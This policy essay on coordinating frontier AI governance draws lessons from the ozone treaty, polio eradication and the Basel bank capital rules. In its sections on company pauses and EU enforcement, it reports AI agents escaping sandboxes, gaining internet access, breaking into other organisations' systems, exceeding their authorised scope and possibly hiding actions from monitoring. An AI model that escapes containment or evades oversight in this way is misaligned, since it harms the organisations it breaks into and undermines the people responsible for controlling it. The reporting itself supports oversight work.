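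Hidden data centres are hard to find, which supports the administration's case, because a limit that only one side kept could leave that side worse off. But the lead protects Americans for a short time at best if open-weight models keep catching up within months. The administration's objection also has limits. In its own diplomacy, the administration wants incident warnings and common tests, neither of which would slow American companies much.

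China's stated position centres on the fifth condition, which is who takes part. *China pitches global AI governance group as the US goes it alone* (Cairns, 2025) reports that Premier Li Qiang called AI governance "fragmented" in July 2025 and asked for a global framework with "broad consensus as soon as possible". He warned that monopolies and restrictions would turn AI into "an exclusive game". Xi said at the White House in September 2026 that AI should remain "always under human control", The Business Times reports in *'Under human control'*.

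China has an obvious interest in this position, because the restrictions it objects to include American ones on chips. It also did not sign the leaders' call, although the call's central demand is almost the same as Xi's. A proposal with a numerical limit and inspections would test China's position. Chinese leaders did not indicate in any of these statements which limit they would accept, or whether foreign inspectors could enter a Chinese data centre.

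Some observers think only partial coordination is realistic. An article in the magazine UN Today describes verification as "close to impossible" for a technology so hard to define and measure, which makes the fourth condition the obstacle. It also raises the seventh condition, since rules written today will need rebuilding within years. Instead of a comprehensive treaty, it proposes a coalition of major powers that align their thresholds and risk categories. A coalition would require fewer signatures, but it would still need the two that are hardest to get.

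The Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch would rather start with existing laws. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues that politicians are losing control of the companies, not the technology, so the sixth condition is the one that matters. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the American government to enforce European law and the laws against hacking now, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. This would need no new treaty, but it would depend on the governments' willingness to act and would do little about a developer that neither can reach.

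## Binding the companies that build AI

When a government joins an agreement on frontier AI, companies have to carry out most of what it promises. They own the models and employ many of the experts who write technical standards. They also do much of their own safety testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. In the smallpox campaign, vaccine that producers considered good enough often failed independent tests, which shows the risk of letting companies test their own products.

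### What a company loses by waiting

Suppose a company with revenue of $60 billion a year delays a model for three months to fix a safety problem, and a tenth of its customers move to a rival that does not wait. The company loses $1.5 billion if those customers come back after the delay and $6 billion a year if they don't. If every rival waited too, the company would lose very little.

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*.

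Companies that have spent heavily on data centres have a strong reason to oppose any limit that would leave those centres idle. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to a count by Tom's Hardware. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, reported $96.2 billion in revenue for the three months to July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have not confirmed the revenue figures reported for them. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Reuters, citing a single source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue run rate had passed $65 billion.

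### How states bound the makers of CFCs

Manufacturers used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists were certain of the damage. Its preamble, published in the Official Journal of the European Communities as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988), calls harmful effects "likely".

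The treaty set numbers. Industrialised members had to hold their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then reduce it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and to 50% from mid-1998. Similar limits applied to production. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, which governments could calculate from factory and customs records. Each chemical counted in proportion to the ozone it destroys:

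calculated level = tonnes of each chemical × its ozone-depleting potential, added up

CFC-11 has an ozone-depletion potential of 1 and CFC-113 has one of 0.8, so 1,000 tonnes of CFC-113 counted as 800 tonnes. A country could therefore choose which CFCs to cut first.

In 1990 the members went further and agreed that industrialised countries would stop producing CFCs by 2000. In 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996, with narrow exceptions for essential uses. Developing countries had until 2010.

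It helped that a few chemical companies made most CFCs. The largest was DuPont, an American company that produced about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1975 it had promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were dangerous, but it opposed regulation for the next decade and gave up most of its research on substitutes around 1980. In 1986 it resumed the research and endorsed international limits. But in early March 1988 its chairman told three US senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

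The new evidence clearly affected DuPont's timing, but the company's commercial position had also changed. Environmental groups were pressing for stricter American rules, which would have let European competitors go on selling CFCs. An international limit would bind those competitors too, and it would create a market for substitutes, which cost more than CFCs and few customers would have bought otherwise. DuPont was well placed to sell them, and CFCs brought in only a few per cent of its revenue.

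Governments also had to stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty, so Article 4 restricted trade with non-members. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from countries that had neither joined nor shown that they met the same limits. Later rules covered exports and products such as refrigerators. A factory outside the treaty could therefore lose most of its foreign customers. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that this kind of restriction can turn a free-rider problem into a coordination problem.

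Poorer countries had done little to cause the damage and did not want to pay more for refrigeration. The 1990 *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* revised the preamble to say that members should bear in mind the "developmental needs of developing countries". That year, members also created a fund, paid for by industrialised countries, to cover the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China and India had stayed out of the treaty, but China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

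### Tightening a limit without a new treaty

Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. But the members can meet and change the limits on chemicals already listed. They try to reach consensus first, but a two-thirds majority that includes enough industrialised and developing countries can decide for everyone.

Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed on one set of changes in Vienna on 7 December 1995. Those for most groups of chemicals were due to take effect for all members eight months later, on 5 August 1996, according to the official notice, United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996). No parliament had to ratify them. Members can use the same process to correct the measure of how much a chemical depletes ozone. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* reduces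 the ozone-depleting potential of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6, so 1,000 tonnes count as 600 instead of 700.

A standing committee deals with members that miss their limits. David Victor assessed this procedure after its first six years and found that the committee had been central to managing individual cases and had already made the treaty more effective.

The ozone layer is slowly recovering. Projections cited in the reference article *Montreal Protocol* show it returning to its 1980 level by about 2040 in much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica. But some of the substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons, are powerful greenhouse gases, and the amended treaty, *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019), now has a separate article to control them.

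### What AI has and lacks

| What helped the ozone treaty | Is it present in frontier AI? |
|---|---|
| A few large producers | Yes for the most capable models, less so for the open-weight models that follow |
| A quantity that governments could count | Only training compute, which loses its meaning as efficiency improves |
| Substitutes that the same companies could sell | No, because safeguards make a model safer but do not replace it |
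| A product that brought the largest producer little of its revenue | No for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main business is AI |
| Trade restrictions on outsiders | The EU can close its market and the United States restricts chip exports, but no AI agreement uses these powers |
| A fund for poorer countries | No |
| Limits that members can tighten without ratification | No, because there is no international limit to tighten |

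Governments could create the last three by negotiation. Substitutes are harder to create, because nobody has a product that earns as much as a frontier model without its dangers. DuPont could give up CFCs and still sell chemicals for refrigerators, but OpenAI would lose the customers who pay for its most capable models if it gave those models up.

The comparison with CFCs works better for a narrow target. Few paying customers need a model's help to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a company that blocks such help probably loses little revenue. A limit on general ability would affect almost everything the company sells. This is another reason to begin with thresholds for particular dangerous capabilities, though blocking them becomes expensive if the safeguards also block legitimate work by doctors and security researchers.

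The ozone case also suggests that regulation can push companies to develop the technology they need to comply. DuPont neglected substitutes when it expected no further regulation and resumed work on them when limits seemed likely. AI companies might invest more in reliable containment and monitoring if they could not sell a model without them.

### Promises that depend on rivals

AI companies have made their own commitments in the meantime, and competition has weakened some of them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer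 releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and keeps the overall risk of severe harm from rising much.

A conditional promise can be reasonable in a coordination problem, and a company that states its condition openly may encourage others to hold back. But all companies must be able to meet the condition at once. At most one company can have a significant lead over all its competitors, so if every company adopted a condition like Anthropic's, at most one would have to pause, and in a close race none would. OpenAI's condition has a different weakness, because one company's careless release can free others from their promises. If a second company then relaxes its safeguards, a third can cite both to justify relaxing its own.

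An international agreement could use a better condition, such as a duty to pause that begins once all the leading developers have accepted it. Governments would then have to check that each of these developers had accepted the duty.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies held back several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, without a treaty and partly without knowing what their rivals would do. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

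In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through flaws the company had not known about, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it repaired these flaws before resuming training.

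Companies have delayed or shelved some models. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, although he implied that the wider industry did not need to slow down.

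These decisions are good evidence that a company can stop by itself when it sees a danger in its own systems, but weaker evidence that it would stop for long. The pauses with known dates lasted about two weeks or less, and a pause in training costs little at first because the company can keep selling the models it already has.

Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to continue. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training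 after security overhaul* (2026). A rival government could not have treated such a pause as compliance with an agreement.

### Slowing down together

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down. He warned that within six to twelve months, AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the internet. His first proposal was to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals.

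Subscribers to the companies' chatbots soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they claim that the four illegally agreed to slow development, which would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company that decides on its own to slow down.

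The claim may fail, because public statements of support do not prove an agreement. But the case shows a real obstacle to coordinating on safety, since competition law exists to stop rivals from jointly limiting what they offer. Amodei foresaw this problem and asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" that would let companies discuss certain safety matters. They could then compare dangerous test results or agree on a common test. A government could also remove much of the problem by setting the limit itself, as governments did for CFCs.

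### The White House Accord

The American government chose a voluntary text. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promised four layers of control:

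1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and attempts to gain unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

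According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord says only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time." The law firm also notes that President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from similar companies in 2023.

The Accord now has deadlines, which the 22 leaders' call and the Paris Call lack. After the companies met with officials on 3 December, the White House said they had agreed to form their internal teams and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

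Anyone will be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor, but a favourable audit will be harder to interpret because the Accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. One company could monitor every action its agents take and another only a small sample, and both could pass an audit of whether their controls work as designed. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to establish standards, which could make the audits comparable. But the companies would be writing the standards for their own audits, and Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

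Legislators have begun to fill some of the gaps. Illinois requires safety audits, and California has passed laws creating a process for validating AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would include independent third-party evaluation.

### What the EU can enforce

The European Commission's AI Office first used its new powers over general-purpose models on 29 August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can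 then evaluate the model itself.

The first hard case began in July, when an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

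On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said companies had reported incidents as the law requires. But she said the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

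It is also uncertain whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests under real-world conditions. Lawyers therefore doubt that it applies to a model that escapes during an internal test. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a Commission official thinks it can apply if the escape affects the EU market. That reading would close a serious gap in rules that generally apply only once a model is on the market, but a court may have to decide whether it is correct.

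By mid-October the Commission had not announced finding any breach, and in late November it was still collecting information. An open letter from three civil society groups and several researchers and members of the European Parliament urges it to use its full powers, up to fines and removal from the market. The letter also points out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The signatories want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about compute and evaluation results.

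The fines are small relative to a frontier developer's revenue. The maximum that Stan reports is 3% of the previous year's turnover, or about 11 days of that year's revenue. OpenAI's revenue was running at just over $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, and 3% of that is about $600 million. If the unconfirmed figure of $70 billion a year is right, OpenAI now earns that much in about three days. A company that breaks the EU's new ban on AI systems for making intimate images without consent faces a higher fine, up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Losing access to the European market would be a much greater threat to a frontier developer than either fine.

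### Would companies accept a common floor?

Some critics expect companies to weaken any common target. Anthropic's change of policy is strong evidence for this, because the company had presented itself as unusually careful and still gave up its firmest promise under competition. The Accord also supports their view, since six companies and a willing government produced a text with no tests or limits. CFC makers also resisted regulation for years while evidence against their product accumulated.

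Others believe that companies want a common minimum because any company that was strict alone would be at a disadvantage. The employees' letter and Amodei's request for a waiver fit this view. OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules in September, according to Reuters. DuPont set a precedent in 1986 when it supported international limits because it preferred rules that also bound its foreign competitors over rules that bound only American companies.

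Both views can be right, because they concern different decisions. A company may sincerely want a floor that applies to everyone and still lobby for one it already meets. It may even prefer one that a smaller competitor cannot afford. Companies also disagree with each other. Google and Meta signed the Accord but not the Paris Call, and Zuckerberg saw no need for a general slowdown.

Governments should therefore welcome the companies' support for common rules but not let them set the threshold or run the test that decides whether a system meets it. Companies have to supply technical knowledge, as vaccine makers did for WHO's production manual, because a rule written without them could be unworkable. People who do not sell the product can still make the final decision. A minimum standard in only one country would also leave its companies exposed to foreign rivals, so American companies have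 more reason to support a national rule if Chinese developers face a similar one.

The minimum standards due on 31 January 2027 will give an early indication of what the six companies will accept. If the tests and limits are the same across companies, governments could adopt them as a first draft of a binding minimum and then tighten them. If each company writes its own, as the signatories of the Seoul commitments did, legislators will have to set a common minimum.

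## Keeping a target in force for decades and revising it

Any minimum standard for AI that governments adopt in 2027 will soon need changing, and somebody will have to pay for testing as long as the standard lasts. Two agreements from 1988 show what can go wrong over decades. Health ministries set out to reach zero cases of polio and have repeatedly missed their deadlines. Bank supervisors set a minimum for the capital banks must hold and have been rewriting the rules around that number ever since.

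### Polio and its deadlines

Polio is a viral disease that mostly affects young children and can paralyse or kill them. In 1988 it paralysed an estimated 350,000 people in more than 125 countries. That May, the World Health Assembly resolved to eradicate it by 2000. WHO, national governments, Rotary International and other organisations formed the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI).

After missing its first date, GPEI aimed for 2005, 2012, 2018, 2023 and 2026. Some of these dates were for stopping transmission and others for certifying that it had stopped. In October 2024 GPEI postponed certification again, to the end of 2027 for the wild virus and the end of 2029 for the main type of outbreak that the vaccine can cause.

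The table shows confirmed cases of paralysis. The figures up to 2024 come from Rotary's *Polio Position 07 October 2025* (2025).

| Year | Wild virus | Vaccine-derived virus |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 37 | 5 |
| 2018 | 33 | 105 |
| 2020 | 140 | 1,113 |
| 2021 | 6 | 688 |
| 2022 | 30 | 880 |
| 2023 | 12 | 529 |
| 2024 | 99 | 463 |
| 2025 | 52 | 245 |
| 2026, incomplete | 62 | 95 |

Wild poliovirus now persists only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Both countries planned to stop it by June 2026, according to the partnership's action plan for that year (GPEI, 2025), but neither did. Afghanistan had 50 cases by early November, according to ANI's *Pakistan reports ninth polio case from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026), compared with 21 in all of 2025. Arab News' *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive* (2026) reports that Pakistan confirmed its twelfth case of the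 year on 4 December, compared with 31 cases in 2025.

Certification has traditionally required three years without any wild virus. Even a two-year wait would now rule out certification by the end of 2027. Under the action plan, the partnership will revise its timeline after reviewing progress in 2026.

### Proving that a country has no polio

Everyone who passed on smallpox had a rash. Polio paralyses only about one infected person in 200, and the others can spread the virus without knowing they have it, so a country with no reported cases may have hundreds of infections.

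To detect polio, health workers look for acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden weakness of the limbs that polio and several other conditions can cause. Each year, a country must find at least one non-polio case for every 100,000 children under 15, or at least two where the risk of polio is high. It must also collect adequate stool samples from at least 80% of patients, normally two samples taken at least a day apart and within 14 days of the start of paralysis.

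A country with ten million children under 15 must therefore find at least 100 such cases a year. If it finds only 30, its report of zero polio is weak evidence, because its health workers are probably missing cases of polio too. An AI agreement could similarly require companies to report minor incidents as well as serious ones. A company that reported unusually few of either would get a closer inspection.

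Laboratories also test sewage, which can reveal the virus before anyone is paralysed. In 2023 there were only 12 cases of wild polio, but 190 environmental samples contained the wild virus. In 2024 there were 99 cases. In the last week of November 2026, Pakistan reported no new cases but two positive samples, one from Islamabad, according to GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026).

### When the vaccine causes outbreaks

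The oral vaccine contains live, weakened virus. It is cheap, anyone can give it as drops, and vaccinated children can pass the weakened virus to others, which gives them some protection too. But where many children are unvaccinated, the weakened virus can circulate for months and regain the ability to paralyse.

Wild poliovirus originally had three types. Type 2 was declared eradicated in 2015, and in 2016 countries stopped using the part of the oral vaccine that protected against it. Children born afterwards had less protection against type 2 viruses left over from earlier vaccination. Outbreaks spread, and the vaccine that health workers used to stop them sometimes started new ones. Cases of all vaccine-derived types rose from 5 in 2016 to 1,113 in 2020.

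A more stable type 2 vaccine came into use in 2021, and the counts have since fallen. *Global Circulating Vaccine-derived Poliovirus (cVDPV)* (2026), a set of WHO data from July 2026, gives 448 type 2 cases for 2024 and 227 for 2025. It is also the source of the last two vaccine-derived totals in the table.

Zero wild polio cases was a sound target in 1988, but by 2020 it covered only about a tenth of the children paralyzed by polio. The partnership responded by adding a second target with its own date. A target can therefore need revision even if its number never changes, because the harm may shift to cases its definition excludes.

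### What held the commitment together and what wore it down

The campaign to eradicate polio has cost more than $20 billion. Rich countries had their own reasons to contribute, since travellers can bring the virus back. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) notes that laboratories detected it in Britain as recently as 2026. Success also made the campaign harder to abandon, because wild cases had fallen by more than 99% and stopping would have put that gain at risk.

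Polio workers are also useful for other purposes. *The Fight To Save What Polio Eradication Built* (Adepoju, 2026) describes a settlement in northern Nigeria where the head of a household refused the vaccine, partly because he suspected foreigners of trying to reduce the population. The family accepted the vaccine after a respected Islamic leader talked with them for several days. More than a year after the campaign, people there still call the organiser about other health problems.

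Private donors have become more important as governments have cut foreign aid. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) raised $1.87 billion in pledges at an event in Abu Dhabi in December 2025, according to its *Investing in Humanity* (2025). The Gates Foundation and Rotary pledged 88% of it. Pakistan pledged $154 million, more than the United States, Germany, Japan and Luxembourg together. Governments give more than these pledges suggest, because Canada and Saudi Arabia had already made multi-year pledges in 2024, as GPEI's *Donors & Financing* notes. But the polio campaign would be in serious trouble without the Gates Foundation and Rotary.

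Before the event, the partnership was short of about $1.7 billion for the years to 2029, mainly because of aid cuts, according to Reuters' *Ending polio still possible, health officials say, as funding cut by 30%* (2025). The pledges reduced the gap to about $440 million. Then, in March 2026, Britain announced that it would end its funding, according to Ravelo's *UK axes funding for Pandemic Fund and Global Polio Eradication Initiative* (2026). Britain had given over $1.75 billion in nearly four decades.

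The partnership had planned to spend $1.132 billion in 2026 but reduced this to $786 million. It says it has had to scale back surveillance in particular. This is dangerous because fewer searches also produce fewer reported cases. Some of the recent fall in vaccine-derived cases could be due to reduced surveillance, but the totals alone don't show how much.

In the last two countries, reaching children is a bigger obstacle than money. The Taliban banned house-to-house vaccination in September 2024, according to VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026). Teams now vaccinate at mosques and other sites, and planners want each site to serve no more than five households. In Pakistan, militants have killed police officers who guard vaccinators, and fighting keeps teams away from some children. Officials there also have to stop vaccinators from inking a child's finger, which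 marks the child as vaccinated, without giving the drops.

The head of the polio eradication programme's independent monitoring board thinks the campaign also suffers from a perception that eradication is something "the West wants", according to Dawn's *Global polio watchdog calls for ‘fresh thinking’ and ‘country ownership’*. The board suggested making a committee of the region's own health ministers responsible for stopping the wild virus there. Memish and Ahmed, who work with the programme, emphasise in *To end polio, we must reach children still being missed* (2026) that parents who lack other basic services lose patience with repeated polio campaigns.

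The target of zero cases lasted because everyone could understand it and nobody could claim to have met it. Each deadline for reaching it helped raise money for a few years, but each missed deadline gave donors another reason to doubt the next. For AI, a deadline for completing a test or hiring an auditor is less risky than one for making a technology safe, because the parties control whether they test or hire on time.

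### Eight per cent

Banks resemble AI companies more than health ministries do, because banks compete for profit, innovate quickly and know more about their own risks than their supervisors do.

A bank's capital is roughly what would be left for its owners if it paid everything it owed. If a bank has assets of $100 billion and owes $95 billion, its capital is $5 billion, and it can lose that much before depositors and other lenders are at risk. Owners usually prefer less capital, because the same profit is then a higher return on their money.

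Setting bank capital requirements is a free-rider problem among countries. American banks complained in the 1980s that Japanese competitors held less capital and could lend more cheaply. *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (Kapstein, 1989) describes how the United States and Britain agreed on a common standard in January 1987, which put pressure on other countries because London and New York were too important for foreign banks to leave.

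The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, made up of central bankers and supervisors from twelve countries, published its first accord in July 1988. It called for international banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. The negotiators arrived at the figure largely by bargaining, as others had with the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests. The committee had no legal power, so each country had to put the rule into its own law, and more than 100 eventually did.

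The next table applies the main 1988 weights to an invented bank.

| Asset | Amount ($ billion) | Weight | Risk-weighted amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of rich countries' governments | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to other banks in rich countries | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Home mortgages | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Loans to companies | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | 57 |

The bank needs capital of 8% of $57 billion, or $4.56 billion. If it has $4.8 billion, its ratio is 8.4% and it complies.

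### How banks lowered the measured risk

All loans to companies had the same weight. A bank could sell a loan it had made to a strong company and lend the money to a weak one at a higher interest rate. Its risk would grow, but its ratio would stay the same.

It could also move loans off its books. Suppose the invented bank sells $20 billion of its company loans to a separate firm it has set up for the purpose. The firm pays by borrowing from investors, and the bank promises to lend it money if those investors withdraw. The 1988 rules required no capital for promises of credit lasting up to one year, so banks made them for 364 days. The bank then lends the $20 billion to other companies. Its reported ratio is 8.4% again, but it now bears the risk of $60 billion in company loans instead of $40 billion. If the rules had counted all $60 billion, its ratio would have been 6.2%.

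*Securitization without Risk Transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) found that when the loans behind such arrangements lost value in the crisis that began in 2007, the banks bore most of the losses and the outside investors bore very little.

The second accord, published in 2004, tried to measure risk more finely. It required capital against short-term credit promises and let large banks estimate many of the weights with their own statistical models. This gave those banks a new way to lower their risk-weighted assets. If the invented bank's model reduced the weight on mortgages from 50% to 15%, its risk-weighted assets would fall to $46.5 billion and its ratio would rise to 10.3%, even though it owned the same assets as before.

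The British mortgage bank Northern Rock got approval for its models in June 2007. This meant it would need less capital, so it planned to pay a higher dividend. In September its depositors queued to withdraw their money. The bank had run out of lenders, so more capital might not have saved it, but under the rules its supervisors used, it had appeared to be getting safer.

In 2013 the Basel Committee asked 32 banking groups to assess the same hypothetical loans. Differences between the banks' models could move a bank's capital ratio from 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%. AI testers also got different results when they gave one AI model the same reading test, though the banks, unlike the testers, gained from a favourable answer.

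The third accord, agreed in 2010 and completed in 2017, responded in several ways:

- It required more of the kind of capital that absorbs losses best, plus an extra buffer that banks could use in bad times.
- It added a leverage ratio. Capital must be at least 3% of total exposures, whatever their weights, so a bank cannot meet this requirement by making its assets look safer.
- It limited the benefit of models. Once the rule is fully in force, a bank's own calculation cannot go below 72.5% of the result from the standard weights. For the invented bank, that is $41.3 billion instead of $57 billion.

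The minimum is still 8%, nearly four decades later. Almost all the change has been in the definition of capital, the weights and the requirements added on top of the minimum.

### Did the rules work?

Defenders of the Basel accords can point to higher bank capital. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson et al., 1999), a report for the Basel Committee, found that the average capital ratio of major banks rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. Jackson and colleagues could not be sure how much of the rise the first accord caused, since markets also rewarded stronger banks and some banks had learned to lower their measured risk. After the third accord, large banks roughly doubled their highest-quality capital relative to risk-weighted assets. They kept lending during the 2020 pandemic, though governments supported their customers on a huge scale.

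*The Dog and the Frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) criticised the growing complexity of the rules, which went from 30 pages in the first accord to 616 in the third. In its sample of about 100 large banks, a simple ratio of capital to total assets predicted which would fail in the crisis better than the risk-weighted ratio did. *The Bankers' New Clothes* (Admati and Hellwig, 2013) argues that the capital requirement is far too low, and that banks should fund 20% to 30% of their total assets with owners' money.

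Banks, by contrast, object that higher requirements make loans more expensive and push lending to funds that the rules don't cover. Lending does shift this way, and strict limits on leading AI companies could similarly send users to developers outside an agreement.

The evidence suggests that the common floor on bank capital has been a limited success. Banks probably hold more capital than they would have without it, but their capital ratios were poor predictors of failure. Credit Suisse reported a ratio of 14.1% for its highest-quality capital at the end of 2022 and needed a rescue three months later, when customers withdrew their money.

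The repairs were also slow. Ten years passed between the run on Northern Rock and the completion of the third accord. Britain then postponed its version of the final rules to January 2027, partly to see what the United States would do. By then the memory of the crisis had faded, and the pressure was to loosen the requirements. In November 2025, American regulators relaxed an extra leverage requirement for the largest banks. A month later, the Bank of England lowered its estimate of how much capital British banks need.

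### Standards that take three years

A technical standard for AI has to be written before it can be revised, and ISO says a standard typically takes about three years from proposal to publication. National delegations have to approve the project, experts write and discuss drafts, and the members then vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. This process gives many countries a say, which is one reason they use the resulting standards.

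The European standards for the AI Act test whether a legal deadline makes the process faster. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the regional standards bodies, to produce standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and cybersecurity, by the end of April 2025. Once the Commission has accepted a standard, companies that follow it can presume that they comply with the corresponding part of the law.

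The committees missed the date. They had started work before legislators finished the Act, which entered into force only in August 2024. They also could not just copy existing international standards. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights, while international standards on risk management mostly help an organisation protect its own objectives. Experts from companies, universities and civil society, many of them volunteers, had to agree on subjects where practice was still new.

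In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC allowed some delayed drafts to skip a final vote if they had passed the earlier vote. This saves months but removes a chance for members to object.

Legislators postponed the duties rather than apply them without standards. Rules for high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Supporters of the delay can reasonably argue that companies should know how to comply before they risk a fine. But the delay also gives companies that dislike a rule a reason to work slowly in the committees that write its standards.

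Frontier developers got no such delay, so the episode is evidence only about how fast standards bodies work.

### How far AI can move in the meantime

If a quantity doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. Over a three-year process, a doubling time of four months gives nine doublings, or 512-fold growth. A doubling time of seven months gives just over five doublings, or about 35-fold growth.

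| Time between revisions | Growth if it doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 16 months, the first European delay | 16 times | 4.9 times |
| 3 years, a typical ISO standard | 512 times | 35 times |
| 5 years, a typical ISO review | 33,000 times | 380 times |

Both doubling times refer to METR's time horizons. Suppose a committee designs a test around tasks that take a skilled person two hours, the limit for current models, and publishes it three years later. By then the test would be far too easy at either rate. Models could handle tasks of about 70 hours at the slower rate and about 1,000 hours, or half a working year, at the faster one.

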